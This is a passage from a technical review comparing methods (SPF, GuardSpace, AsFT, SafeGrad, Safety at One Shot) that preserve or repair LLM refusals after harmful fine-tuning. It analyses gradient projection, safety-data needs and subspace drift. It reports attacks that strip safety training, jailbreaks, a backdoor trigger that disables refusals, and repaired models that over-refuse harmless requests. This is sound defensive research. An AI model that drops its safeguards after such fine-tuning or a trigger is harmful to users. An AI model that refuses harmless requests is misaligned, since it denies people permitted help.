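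Some of this concentration has nothing to do with safety. A linear layer's gradient is a sum of one term δxᵀ for each token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. A 40-token request and refusal gives a gradient of rank at most 40, and so does a 40-token long-division problem. The measured gradients must have come from longer text, because even 100 pieces don't capture everything, so the concentration in the first 20 is a real regularity. Showing that it is specific to safety would require a comparison with task gradients computed on equally long text.

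A low rank within one gradient also doesn't mean that different safety examples share directions. Two gradients can each have rank 20 and share no directions. The subspace in the three-weight example came from comparing several gradients, which is a different calculation from finding the rank of one.

When the researchers took models damaged by harmful fine-tuning and moved the weights only along the 20 largest components of the safety gradient, refusals returned to their original level. This is good evidence that a few directions are enough to repair safety training, but protecting it may take more. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is at least 1, and fine-tuning lowers a until the sum falls below 1. Raising b would restore the refusal, but freezing b beforehand would not have kept the model refusing.

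### What the guarantees require

Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with SPF still converges on the task and that safety drift stays within a bound. A bound on drift normally starts from a limit ℓ on the curvature of the safety loss. If a step has no component along the current safety gradient, the safety loss can rise by at most

½ℓη²‖g̃‖²

Over T steps, with projected gradients of norm at most G, the total rise is at most ½ℓη²TG². Halving the learning rate η and doubling the number of steps halves this bound while letting the weights move about as far. A small enough learning rate, with more steps to compensate, can therefore make the rise as small as one likes.

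This argument assumes plain gradient descent and a subspace that contains the true safety gradient at every step. If part of the safety gradient lies outside the subspace, each step can raise the safety loss by up to η‖g̃‖ times the length of that part. The possible increase over T steps is then proportional to ηT, so lowering the learning rate no longer helps if the number of steps rises in proportion.

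Convergence on the task also needs an assumption about the subspace. Projected training stops when the projected gradient is zero, which can happen far from the lowest task loss if the remaining task gradient lies entirely in the protected subspace. One sufficient condition is that projection always keeps at least a fixed fraction c of the task gradient's squared length. It is also common to assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which says that ½‖g‖² is at least μ times the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. With a learning rate η of at most 1/ℓ, where ℓ now limits the curvature of the task loss, each step then multiplies the gap by at most 1 − cμη. If 90% of the task gradient's squared length lies in the protected subspace, c is 0.1 and training may take ten times as many steps as it would without projection.

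*Safety at One Shot* uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition to prove that the number of gradient descent steps needed for repair depends on the effective rank r of the curvature, not on the number of weights. But under the same condition and the same limit on curvature, ordinary gradient descent already converges at a rate independent of the number of weights, without the extra factor of r, even when the rank is high. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a low-rank safety gradient would make repair easier.

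Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that SPF maintains task performance and recovers nearly all of the original safety, even when the fine-tuning data is adversarial. They also find that it withstands both long fine-tuning and jailbreak attacks that adapt to the model.

### GuardSpace

GuardSpace, from *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), protects directions in the inputs to each layer, as GPM does, and adapts the idea to LoRA. It selects which part of the weights to train and restricts what that part can change.

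The method begins by running harmful prompts through the safety-trained model and recording the inputs to each linear layer as the columns of a matrix X. It computes C = XXᵀ, which measures how strongly these inputs extend in each direction. For a layer with weight matrix W, it then decomposes the product

WC = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

and multiplies every piece by the inverse of C, which turns the sum back into W. The pieces now appear in order of how much they contribute to the layer's output on harmful prompts.

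A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the effect of including C. Suppose W multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by 2, and harmful prompts produce the inputs (10, 0) and (0, 1). Decomposing W alone would rank the second piece higher because its weight is larger. In WC the values are 100 and 2, so the first piece ranks higher.

GuardSpace freezes the high-ranking pieces and uses the 128 lowest-ranking ones as the starting values of the LoRA matrices B and A, whose product normally starts at zero. To check the ranking, the researchers deleted low-ranking pieces without any fine-tuning. Even with 1,024 deleted, attacks succeeded only about 2% to 5% of the time. But when they initialized the adapter with 1,024 pieces, the harmful score rose sharply after fine-tuning, so pieces that can be deleted safely may still be unsafe to train.

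Freezing part of the weights does not stop the trainable part from changing the model's answers to harmful prompts, and the second half of the method addresses this. GuardSpace finds the directions in which C is zero, meaning that no recorded harmful prompt has any component along them. It builds the matrix P that projects onto these directions, and the layer then computes

(W′ + BAP)x

where W′ is the original W minus the starting value of BAP, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For any recorded input x, Px = 0. The layer's output is then W′x, whatever values training gives to A and B.

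P is the same projection as GPM's I − MMᵀ when M spans all the recorded inputs. GPM applies it to the gradient, where AdamW's rescaling can undo it, while GuardSpace builds it into the layer itself, beyond the reach of any optimiser.

The guarantee is exact only for the first token of the reply to a recorded prompt. If every layer gives its original output at every position in the prompt, that token keeps its original probabilities. Later tokens also depend on the reply so far, such as the "Sorry" that the model has just written, and GuardSpace records prompts without answers. For other harmful prompts, protection depends on how much their inputs resemble the recorded ones.

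Directions with exactly zero input are probably also rare. The projector in the main experiments uses 520 prompts, which at 20 tokens each would give 10,400 input vectors, more than the 4,096 inputs of a layer in Llama-2-7B. A working version would have to treat very small values as zero, as GPM does with its threshold, which would make the protection approximate.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples of maths problems mixed with harmful data. The harmful scores were:

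| Method | Clean data | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | Mean maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | 24.5% |
| SafeInstr | 5.2% | 13.2% | 17.6% | 37.2% | 43.6% | 21.0% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% | 24.3% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 25.9% |

The original model scored 2.4%, so GuardSpace kept safety almost unchanged. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests that the test used 250 prompts and that the scores in GuardSpace's row differ by only a few answers. With 10% harmful data, GuardSpace kept the harmful score to 3.2% for Qwen-2-7B and 2.8% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 30% and 50% for plain LoRA.

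The GuardSpace experiments also isolate the effect of projection, which the SafeGrad experiments don't do. With 10% harmful data, removing the projector from GuardSpace raised the harmful score from 3.6% to 52%, close to plain LoRA's 56%. Keeping the projector but starting the adapter at zero gave 5.2%. GuardSpace never trains on refusals, so safety training cannot explain the benefit, and the starting values explain very little of it.

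Projection barely reduced accuracy, from 28.6% to 28%. This comparison is fairer than the one with plain LoRA, because GuardSpace's adapter has a rank of 128 and the standard LoRA setup used a rank of 8. But Llama-2-7B solved few of the maths problems under any method, so the test provides little evidence about tasks on which fine-tuning teaches the model a lot.

GuardSpace's success is evidence that projection works, but not that gradient conflict causes the damage. The method never computes a safety gradient or tests for conflict. It may work on poisoned data because the inputs from harmful training examples overlap with the recorded ones. That would also explain why the harmful score doesn't rise with the share of harmful data.

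### Three meanings of "safety direction"

Papers on these methods use "safety direction" for three different vectors:

| Meaning | What the vector describes | How to compute it | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | The weight change that raises the safety loss fastest from the current position | Take the gradient on safety examples | A-GEM, SafeGrad, SPF |
| Input direction | A pattern that harmful prompts produce in a layer's inputs | Run the prompts through the model | GuardSpace |
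| Alignment difference | The weight change that turned an unaligned model into a safety-trained one | Subtract the unaligned model's weights from the trained model's | AsFT |

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an input direction has 4,096 entries, while a gradient direction has 16.8 million, one for each weight. Protecting one input direction rules out 4,096 independent weight changes because it fixes how all 4,096 outputs respond to that input pattern, whereas protecting one gradient direction rules out only one.

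Each row of a layer's gradient is a combination of the layer's inputs, so the vectors v in the pieces σuvᵀ of a safety gradient are also input directions. Their ranking reflects how strongly the safety loss depends on them. Projecting the leading v vectors out of a layer's task gradient could therefore protect the weak but important features that GPM can miss.

The alignment difference is the total change in the weights over alignment training, whereas a gradient describes the slope of the loss at one point. The gradient at the end of that training therefore need not point along the alignment difference.

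### AsFT and the narrow basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the alignment difference as a guide for fine-tuning. They write it as

d = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

AsFT splits the total weight change Δ made so far by fine-tuning into a part along d and a part Δ⊥ orthogonal to it. It then trains on

task loss + λ‖Δ⊥‖²

with λ set to 1. The penalty discourages movement away from the line through the two models but doesn't forbid it.

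The researchers added the penalty because of an experiment in which they moved the weights by different distances and measured safety. Llama-2-7B stayed safe over long distances along d, but became unsafe after a short distance in the direction that fine-tuning on harmful data produces. They found the same shape in Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and call it a narrow safety basin.

SPF keeps updates away from a safety direction, while AsFT penalises updates for leaving one. The two rules would contradict each other if both meant the same vector. Consider a model with two weights, where x measures movement along d and y measures movement across it. Safety training has taken the model from x = −10 to x = 0, and the safety loss is

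0.001x² + y²

At the point (1, 0.1), the safety gradient is (0.002, 0.2), which points almost entirely along y. Projecting the update off this gradient removes nearly all movement in y. AsFT also penalises movement in y. Both methods leave movement in x almost unrestricted. In this basin, going back to x = −10 raises the safety loss no more than moving y by about 0.3.

Both methods can therefore work in the same model if its safety gradient is mostly orthogonal to the alignment difference d, movement along d stays safe for as far as fine-tuning goes, and the task can be learned with only small changes orthogonal to d. If the safety gradient pointed along d instead, projection would block movement along d while AsFT penalised movement in all other directions, so using both would leave very little room to learn the task.

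AsFT's penalty ignores the sign of movement along d, so it allows a step directly back to the unaligned model. *LSSF* (2026), which repairs models after fine-tuning, treats such a step as part of the damage. It describes the weight change from fine-tuning as a useful task shift, minus a safety shift, plus a redundant remainder, and adds a low-rank safety component to cancel the subtracted safety shift. If that shift is large, AsFT leaves the most dangerous direction unpenalized.

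The available measurements suggest that updates move little along the full alignment difference. Yang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.0006 between d and the updates from harmful fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues also found cosines close to zero between gradients from harmless data and the direction back to the pretrained weights. These results don't rule out the *LSSF* account, because its safety component is only a low-rank part of the difference, and a small part of a very long vector barely affects the cosine.

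Orthogonality to d can't distinguish a harmful update from a harmless one, because almost any direction in such a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to d. Yang and colleagues interpret their tiny cosine as a sign that harmful updates are especially orthogonal to d, since random directions had an average cosine of 0.0085. But at either cosine, over 99.99% of the squared length is orthogonal to d.

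AsFT may therefore work simply by keeping the weights close to their safety-trained values. If almost all of any update is orthogonal to d, ‖Δ⊥‖² is almost equal to ‖Δ‖², and the method penalises the total distance from those values. Such a penalty would preserve refusals along with the model's other behaviour, and would limit learning on any task that needs large weight changes. Replacing d with a random vector would test this explanation, because a distance penalty should work equally well with either vector.

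In the original experiments, AsFT did not seem to reduce task accuracy. On news classification with Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over harmful ratios from 0 to 20%, its harmful score was 4.1%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, and its task accuracy was slightly higher (83.8% against 83.3%).

### An outside comparison

Kim and colleagues compared their own defence with AsFT and two related methods, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA. After fine-tuning, SafeLoRA projects the LoRA weights of selected layers onto a subspace derived from the alignment difference. SaLoRA, like GuardSpace, uses activations on safety examples to restrict the adapter. The researchers describe SPF, GuardSpace and SafeGrad but did not run them.

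Safety-trained models were fine-tuned on harmless maths problems, then tested with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak prompt. An attack counted as successful if the answer didn't begin with a known refusal phrase.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: attack success | Llama-2-7B: maths accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 25.9% | 36.2% | 5.8% | 25.3% |
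| AsFT | 5.3% | 19.7% | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| SafeLoRA | 8.3% | 31.1% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| SaLoRA | 30.8% | 38.7% | 6.6% | 23.2% |
| WSR-LoRA (their own) | 7.4% | 33.5% | 4.2% | 24.0% |

AsFT gave the lowest attack success on both models, but it also prevented much of the learning. On news classification with Llama-2-7B, where the model has less to learn, it reduced accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. A penalty on distance would produce this pattern. These runs used three passes through the data instead of the original ten, and a learning rate six times as high, so a smaller λ might have given a better balance.

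AsFT's safety benefit wasn't stable either. When Kim and colleagues took their safety data from BeaverTails instead of their usual collection, attack success on Llama-2-7B after maths training was 19.9% with AsFT and 13.9% with plain LoRA.

SaLoRA did worse than no defence on both models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also left it out of their comparison because it scored below every other baseline. Restricting an adapter with activation data is evidently not enough by itself. Kim and colleagues had SaLoRA protect 32 safety directions per layer, whereas GuardSpace's projector blocks every direction that the recorded harmful prompts use to any real extent. This might explain the difference in results, but a direct test of GuardSpace by another group would be more informative.

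Kim and colleagues propose WSR-Tune, a defence that combines input directions with gradients. It finds the main directions of each layer's inputs on safety examples and rewrites the weight matrix in those coordinates, so that each new coefficient determines how one output responds to one input direction. It then freezes the 10% of coefficients with the largest safety-loss gradients and trains the rest. WSR-LoRA applies the same idea to an adapter.

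In full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on maths, WSR-Tune cut attack success from 20.8% to 6.9%, while maths accuracy fell from 41.2% to 39%. Freezing the same share of the original weights, chosen by the same gradient test, gave 9.2% attack success and 40.4% accuracy. Most of the protection therefore came from using the safety gradient to decide what to freeze. Freezing input directions instead lowered attack success by another 2.3 percentage points and accuracy by 1.4 points.

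## How much safety data the projection needs

Methods that protect a safety gradient rely on the second premise, that a few safety examples are enough to identify the directions to protect. SafeGrad works about as well with ten examples as with 200, and *Safety at One Shot* reports repairing badly damaged models with a single example. This looks like strong evidence, but the number of examples needed may depend on whether a provider uses them to estimate a direction, train the model, or measure how safe the result is. For instance, ten may be plenty for training but far too few for measuring safety.

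### Estimating a direction

How many examples it takes to estimate a safety gradient depends on how much the examples differ. Suppose the gradient from one example typically has a cosine of c with the average gradient over all requests of that kind, and whatever is left over in each gradient is unrelated to the leftovers in the others. The average over n examples then has a cosine with the true average of

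1 / √(1 + (1 − c²)/(nc²))

If c is 0.5, ten examples give a cosine of 0.88 and 100 give 0.99. If c is only 0.1, ten give 0.30 and 100 give 0.71. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger model doesn't need more examples unless its gradients vary more between examples. But the formula covers only the kinds of request that the provider sampled. A thousand questions about weapons would estimate the safety gradient for weapons very well but might estimate the one for fraud poorly.

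In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) varied the number of safety examples in a method that uses projection to remove the part of each task update that lies in a safety subspace. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. Their safety score averages the refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Safety examples | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
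| Task score | 61.6 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 |

The original model scored 91.4 on safety, and plain LoRA reduced this to 43.6. SafeAnchor prevented 83% of this loss with 100 examples and 87% with 1,000. Increasing the number of examples from 500 to 1,000 added 0.2 points, much less than the standard deviation of 0.9 between repeated runs.

SafeAnchor also trains on its safety examples, but projection without that training already reached 82.4 with the default 500 examples. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the estimated directions, so this is fairly good evidence that 100 examples are enough for projection. The researchers didn't test fewer than 100.

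### SafeGrad with ten examples

Yi and colleagues tried much smaller sets. These are SafeGrad's results for Gemma-3-4B on film reviews, with 10% harmful data:

| Safety examples | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 4.6% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Task accuracy | 93.8% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 93.7% |

Plain fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 51%. The size of the safety set made no clear difference, given that a score of 4% on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

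We can't tell from these results how many examples it takes to estimate a direction, because SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient to every update. The size of the set probably had little effect on how precise each estimate was anyway. If the safety batches contain ten examples, as the task batches do, every step uses ten examples whether the set holds ten or 200. A larger set only adds variety between steps. Over 1,000 steps, training would use each example 1,000 times if the set held ten and about 50 times if it held 200.

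Protection seems to carry over between kinds of harm. BeaverTails, the source of both the safety examples and the test prompts, has 14 harm categories, so ten examples with one label each would miss at least four. Assuming the test prompts cover the categories evenly, those four alone would have raised the harmful score to about 15% if refusals in them had weakened as much as they did without a defence.

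Mixing safety examples into the customer's data takes many more of them than projection does. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added random safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained Llama 2 7B on the result. The attack success rate was 50.7% with 50 safety examples, 27.4% with 150, 14.4% with 250 and 7.1% with 1,000. But 50 examples in 20,000 give the safety gradient very little weight, whereas its weight in SafeGrad doesn't depend on the number of safety examples. Pham and colleagues may also have started from the version of Llama 2 without safety training. If so, their examples had to teach refusals from scratch, which should take more data than preserving them.

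### Why a full distribution carries more information

SafeGrad needs so few examples largely because of its KL loss. With ten examples, its harmful score was 4.6% using the KL loss and 31.5% using an ordinary refusal loss. Yi and colleagues report that the refusal loss needs at least 100 examples to come close.

The difference arises because the KL loss detects changes that the refusal loss misses. Suppose the original model starts its answer to a harmful prompt with "Sorry" 60% of the time, "I" (as in "I can't help") 35% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time. Fine-tuning swaps the last two probabilities, so "I" falls to 5% and "Sure" rises to 35%. If the stored refusal begins with "Sorry", the refusal loss on this token stays at −ln 0.6, or 0.51, even though the model has become seven times as likely to comply. The KL loss rises from zero to 0.35 ln(0.35/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.35), or about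 0.58.

For a 20-token refusal and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the refusal loss depends on 20 probabilities and the KL loss on two million. Most of the two million are close to zero and have little effect, so the KL loss's advantage is much smaller than the count suggests. But the KL loss still constrains every likely alternative at each position, including other ways to refuse and the most likely ways to comply.

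This extra information comes from the original model, which has already had safety training. The prompts serve only as inputs for comparing the two models. Counting examples therefore understates how much safety data SafeGrad uses.

Memorisation probably makes the refusal loss even worse. A model that sees the same ten refusals 1,000 times can memorise them, and the gradient then contains little information about how the model treats other requests.

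### Repairing a model with one example

*Safety at One Shot*, an ICLR 2026 paper, addresses a different task, which is to restore refusals after fine-tuning has removed them. The researchers first damaged several models, in most cases with 100 harmful examples. They then trained each one for ten passes on a single question, "How can I bypass system security checks?", paired with a short refusal. The attack success rates on 330 harmful requests were:

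| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked just as well after 1,000 harmful examples. It also worked on a Llama model with a hidden trigger phrase that switched refusals off. Attack success with the trigger fell from 92.7% to zero, although the repair example didn't contain the trigger. When the researchers trained Llama on a database-query task mixed with 100 harmful examples, the repair lowered its task score only from 97.3 to 97.1. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the repair of GPT-4.1 used ten, and attack success fell from 96.4% to zero.

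The researchers chose the single training example from 256 harmful questions paired with refusals. They looked for the one that would bring the repaired model closest to the original on harmful prompts while keeping it close to the fine-tuned model on the task. The selection therefore uses many more harmful prompts than the training does.

The choice matters. On a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, three examples about unspecified harm lowered the rate to 0.3% or less. Examples about a particular kind of harm were less reliable:

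| Topic of the single example | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud | 3.0% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Hate and violence | 12.4% |
| Financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Even the malware example restored refusals far beyond malware. If the test prompts cover eleven categories evenly, restoring refusals for malware alone would have left the model complying with about 87% of harmful requests. It instead complied with one in six, so the recovery was broad but incomplete.

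### Testing the argument from low rank

*Safety at One Shot* attributes the repair to the low rank of safety gradients, meaning that gradients from different examples are concentrated in the same few components, so one example is enough to find them. Zhang and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they estimate SPF's dominant safety direction from one example.

The evidence that different examples share components is a comparison between the gradient from one example and the average gradient over the whole safety set. For each weight matrix, the researchers take the singular value decomposition of both gradients and measure the overlap

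φ = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / min(rank U, rank Ū)

The columns of U are directions from the single example's gradient, the columns of Ū are directions from the average, and ‖UᵀŪ‖² is the sum of the squared inner products between the two sets. The result is 0 if the sets are orthogonal and 1 if the smaller set lies within the span of the larger. For the three examples about unspecified harm, φ was between 0.75 and 0.88 in the Llama models and between 0.89 and 0.94 in Mistral and Qwen.

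These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many directions each set contains, which the formula does not specify. Two random sets of 20 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.005, but this rises to 0.85 if one of the sets has 3,500 directions. The measure also ignores sign, so a gradient and its opposite would score 1.

A more important problem is that U describes only half of each gradient. A linear layer's gradient is a sum of terms δxᵀ. The columns of U come from the output-side vectors δ, while the other singular vectors, V, come from the inputs x. If every example ends in much the same refusal, the δ vectors will tend to be alike even when the requests have nothing in common. A high overlap in U therefore suggests that the examples call for the same change in output, but not that they call for it on the same inputs. Comparing the V vectors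 would be a better test of coverage.

Refusals are repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues found a token entropy of 9.18 for safety data and 12.05 for general instruction data. If these figures are in bits, they correspond to about 580 equally common tokens for the safety data and about 4,200 for the general data. The diversity of two-token sequences was also lower in the safety data, at 0.048 compared with 0.205.

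Low rank isn't unique to safety. Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix of a Llama model on 100 safety examples and on 100 science questions. By their criterion, its rank was 8 for safety and 11 for science. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for safety and 27% for science. Safety is more concentrated, but low rank alone probably doesn't mean that one safety example is enough. By the same reasoning, two or three science questions would nearly suffice to protect a model's knowledge of science, which is hard to believe. The more repetitive answers in the safety examples could also explain some of the difference in rank.

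Guo, Wu and Yiu found a sharper contrast in LoRA weights. About eight directions held 90% of the total for safety examples, while a random sample of training data produced a nearly flat spectrum. Their safety set is supposed to include harmless prompts with helpful answers, so repeated refusals may not explain the whole effect. Finding eight such directions takes at least eight examples, since each contributes only one gradient. SPF can work with a single example because it splits that example's gradient matrix into components, but these may not include the directions that matter for other requests.

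### Repair is easier than protection

One example can restore refusals because fine-tuning apparently leaves much of the original safety training in place. Guo and colleagues read out the tokens that each layer of a fine-tuned model favoured as it began to answer harmful prompts. Refusal tokens still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but compliance tokens gained more. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights. The phrase contains no new information about what is dangerous, so it must draw on something the model already has.

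One of the repair examples in *Safety at One Shot* supports the same explanation. It pairs "Tell me something bad" with "I don't understand what you're asking for", which is barely a refusal and doesn't mention any particular danger. It still lowered attack success on the damaged Llama models to zero.

Projection during fine-tuning has to block every direction that could weaken a refusal, and one safety example may not be enough to identify them all. Suppose a model refuses a request when its score is above zero. The score is b + w for weapons requests and b + f for fraud requests, where b is a general tendency to refuse. The model starts with b = 1 and w = f = 0, so it refuses both. A task update would change (b, w, f) by (−1, 0, −1).

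The provider has one safety example, about weapons. The weapons score rises fastest when b and w increase equally, so the protected direction is (1, 1, 0). Projection changes the update to (−0.5, 0.5, −1). The weapons score stays at 1, but the fraud score falls to −0.5, and the model now helps with fraud. Without projection, the fraud score would have fallen to −1, so the weapons example prevented some of the loss.

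The same example can repair the damage afterwards. Training on it until b and w have each risen by 0.6 brings the fraud score up to 0.1, and the model refuses again. This also raises the weapons score to 2.2, and the higher b moves the model towards refusing harmless requests.

The shared part, b, carries over to projection. If most of the damage from fine-tuning is to b, one good example is enough to identify most of what needs protecting. If fine-tuning also weakens particular refusals separately, the provider needs examples of each.

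The repair results also make it unclear whether projection is worth using. In *Safety at One Shot*, the repair took one or two minutes of GPU time and left task performance nearly unchanged, while SafeGrad roughly quadruples the compute needed for training. A provider could fine-tune normally and repair the model before releasing it, if the repair withstands attacks that weren't tested in the paper.

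### What the safety set leaves out

Pham and colleagues tested whether covering different harms in the examples helps. With 150 examples, balancing the sample across harm categories lowered the attack success rate from 27.4% to 23.4%, and also restricting it to refusals lowered the rate to 20.4%. With 350 examples, balancing made almost no difference (10.7%, against 10.5% for a random sample). A random sample of that size probably already includes all the common categories.

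A stricter test would leave a whole category out of the safety set. For example, the provider would build the set without malware examples, fine-tune with projection, and then measure only refusals of malware requests. None of the four studies that varied the safety examples reports this test.

They do differ in how independent their tests are:

| Study | Source of safety examples | Source of harmful test prompts | Did it measure refusals of harmless prompts? |
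|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | No |
| Guo, Wu and Yiu | BeaverTails | HarmBench | No |
| *Safety at One Shot* | Mostly Anthropic's red-teaming data | HEx-PHI and AdvBench | Not with a dedicated test |
| Pham and colleagues | Anthropic's red-teaming data, rewritten | BeaverTails and SALAD-Bench | Yes |

SafeAnchor's result is more convincing than SafeGrad's because its safety data and test prompts come from separate sources. However, SafeAnchor also uses 200 HarmBench prompts during training to decide when the model needs repair. If these overlap with the 200 test prompts, the test is less independent than it looks.

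A different dataset may still contain the same kinds of requests. None of the four studies measured refusals in languages other than English or late in a long conversation. Such inputs could differ from the safety examples far more than one English question differs from another.

### Measuring the result

Measuring safety takes much more data than training for it. The repaired Llama-3.1 model complied with none of the 330 test requests, but its true compliance rate could still be as high as 0.9% at the 95% confidence level. Within a single category of 30 requests, the rate could be as high as about 10%. A provider would need about 5,000 prompts per model to distinguish reliably between true harmful scores of 3.5% and 4.6%, the lowest and highest in SafeGrad's comparison.

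The provider also has to decide whether to count harmful answers, refusals or both. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard to detect harmful answers and a separate model, trained on 2,640 human-labelled answers, to detect refusals. An answer can be harmless without being a refusal, for instance when the model replies to a dangerous question with nonsense.

Neither measure detects over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. *Safety at One Shot* found that general knowledge and conversation scores hardly changed after repair, but those tests contain few questions that sound dangerous. The repaired Llama-3.1 model had an attack success rate of zero, compared with 1.5% for the original, so it had become stricter. Its reply to a question about pipe bombs ended "Please follow safety guidelines", nearly copying the last sentence of its one training example. When the researchers instead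 moved the weights along the main components of the safety gradient, a correction below 0.8 times the standard size left many harmful answers, while one above 1.2 times made the model refuse harmless requests.

Pham and colleagues found that adding too many safety examples made the model refuse questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Liu and colleagues likewise found that training on repetitive refusals often leads to over-refusal. A provider who enlarges the safety set to cover more harms should therefore also add harmless prompts with helpful answers.

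## Whether the protected directions stay valid as the weights move

The third premise is that the protected directions stay valid as the weights move. A defence relies on this premise less if it recomputes the directions often. GuardSpace computes them once and freezes them. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar constraint, which multiplies every weight update by a projection matrix calculated in advance from the safety-trained model. SafeAnchor refreshes its directions after each task. SafeGrad and A-GEM recompute the safety gradient at every training step.

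Computing the directions more often isn't always better, because an estimate made at every step usually comes from a small batch, while a provider who computes them once can use hundreds of safety examples.

### How training can curve into a sensitive direction

In a paper from February 2026, Springer and colleagues make the main theoretical argument against relying on directions computed at the start. They consider a model whose safety loss is already at its minimum. The safety gradient is then zero, so the first-order formula predicts no change at all. The next term in the approximation gives

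change in L_s ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

where Δ is the total change in the weights so far and F is the Fisher matrix on safety examples. A move of a given length does far more damage in some directions than in others. Springer and colleagues define the sensitive subspace as the span of the d most damaging directions, which are the leading eigenvectors of F.

Their argument needs three conditions:

- A few directions account for almost all of the sensitivity.
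- The task gradient starts with almost no component along those directions.
- The curvature of the task loss turns the task gradient towards those directions as the weights move.

Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, g the task gradient at the start, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. After a short period of plain gradient descent,

Δ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The term −tg has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, but Hg can have a large one. When it does, movement into the subspace grows with t². The safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴.

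A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Both weights start at zero, and the losses are

task loss = −x + cxy

safety loss = ½λy²

The safety loss depends only on y. The task gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so training at first raises x and leaves y unchanged. Once x is positive, lowering y also reduces the task loss, so y starts to fall. To leading order, x = t and y = −ct²/2, which makes the safety loss λc²t⁴/8. With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the safety loss is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2. Training for twice as long makes the safety loss 16 times as large, even though the two gradients did not conflict at the start.

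This fourth-power law predicts a slow start, although Springer and colleagues offer it as an explanation for sudden safety failures. If the task gradient had a small component ε along y from the start, that component alone would raise the safety loss by ½λε²t², which is more than the curvature effect until t reaches 2ε/c. So curvature matters most in long runs on tasks that look harmless at first.

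### Why this drift does not defeat projection

Springer and colleagues conclude that projection gives only temporary protection, because curvature brings training back into the sensitive subspace. Their theorem describes gradient descent without projection, so it does not establish this conclusion for a method that projects at every step.

In the two-weight model, the task gradient at any point is (−1 + cy, cx), and projecting y out sets the second entry to zero. Curvature still turns the task gradient towards y, but if the provider projects at every step, y and the safety loss both stay at zero, however large c is. By t = 2, the task loss has fallen by 2.00 instead of 2.05, so the protection slows task learning very little. This assumes plain gradient descent, because AdamW can bring back some of the movement along y.

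The theorem is a better argument against defences that only examine gradients at the start, such as picking training examples with little initial conflict.

### When the sensitive direction turns

A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive direction itself changes. Keep the same task loss, but replace the safety loss with

safety loss = ½λ(y − kx²/2)²

The safest weights now lie along the curve y = kx²/2 instead of the straight line y = 0. At the starting point, the safety gradient and the Fisher matrix are the same as before, so the provider would again protect y. The projection holds y at zero while x grows to t, so the model leaves the curve and the safety loss becomes λk²t⁴/8. With λ = 100 and k = 0.1, the loss is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2. These are the same losses that curvature caused in the earlier example, which used no projection.

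The fixed projection may still be worth having. With c and k both at 0.1, training without it would bend away from the safe curve, and the safety loss at t = 2 would be about 8. But the fixed projection can also cause damage that ordinary training would not. If k is −0.1 instead, the safe curve bends the same way as the ordinary training path, which stays almost exactly on the curve and has a safety loss of about 0.0002 at t = 2. The fixed projection raises that loss to 2.0.

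This last case also breaks the fourth-power law, although it meets all three conditions. The proof leaves a remainder of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, and here the neglected terms cancel the predicted rise. Springer and colleagues show in an appendix that the law still holds under rotation if the curvature effect is stronger than a constant that measures how fast the subspace turns. The correction in that appendix grows with t², as fast as the drift itself, so it can't be ignored, although their main text says rotation affects only constant factors and lower-order corrections.

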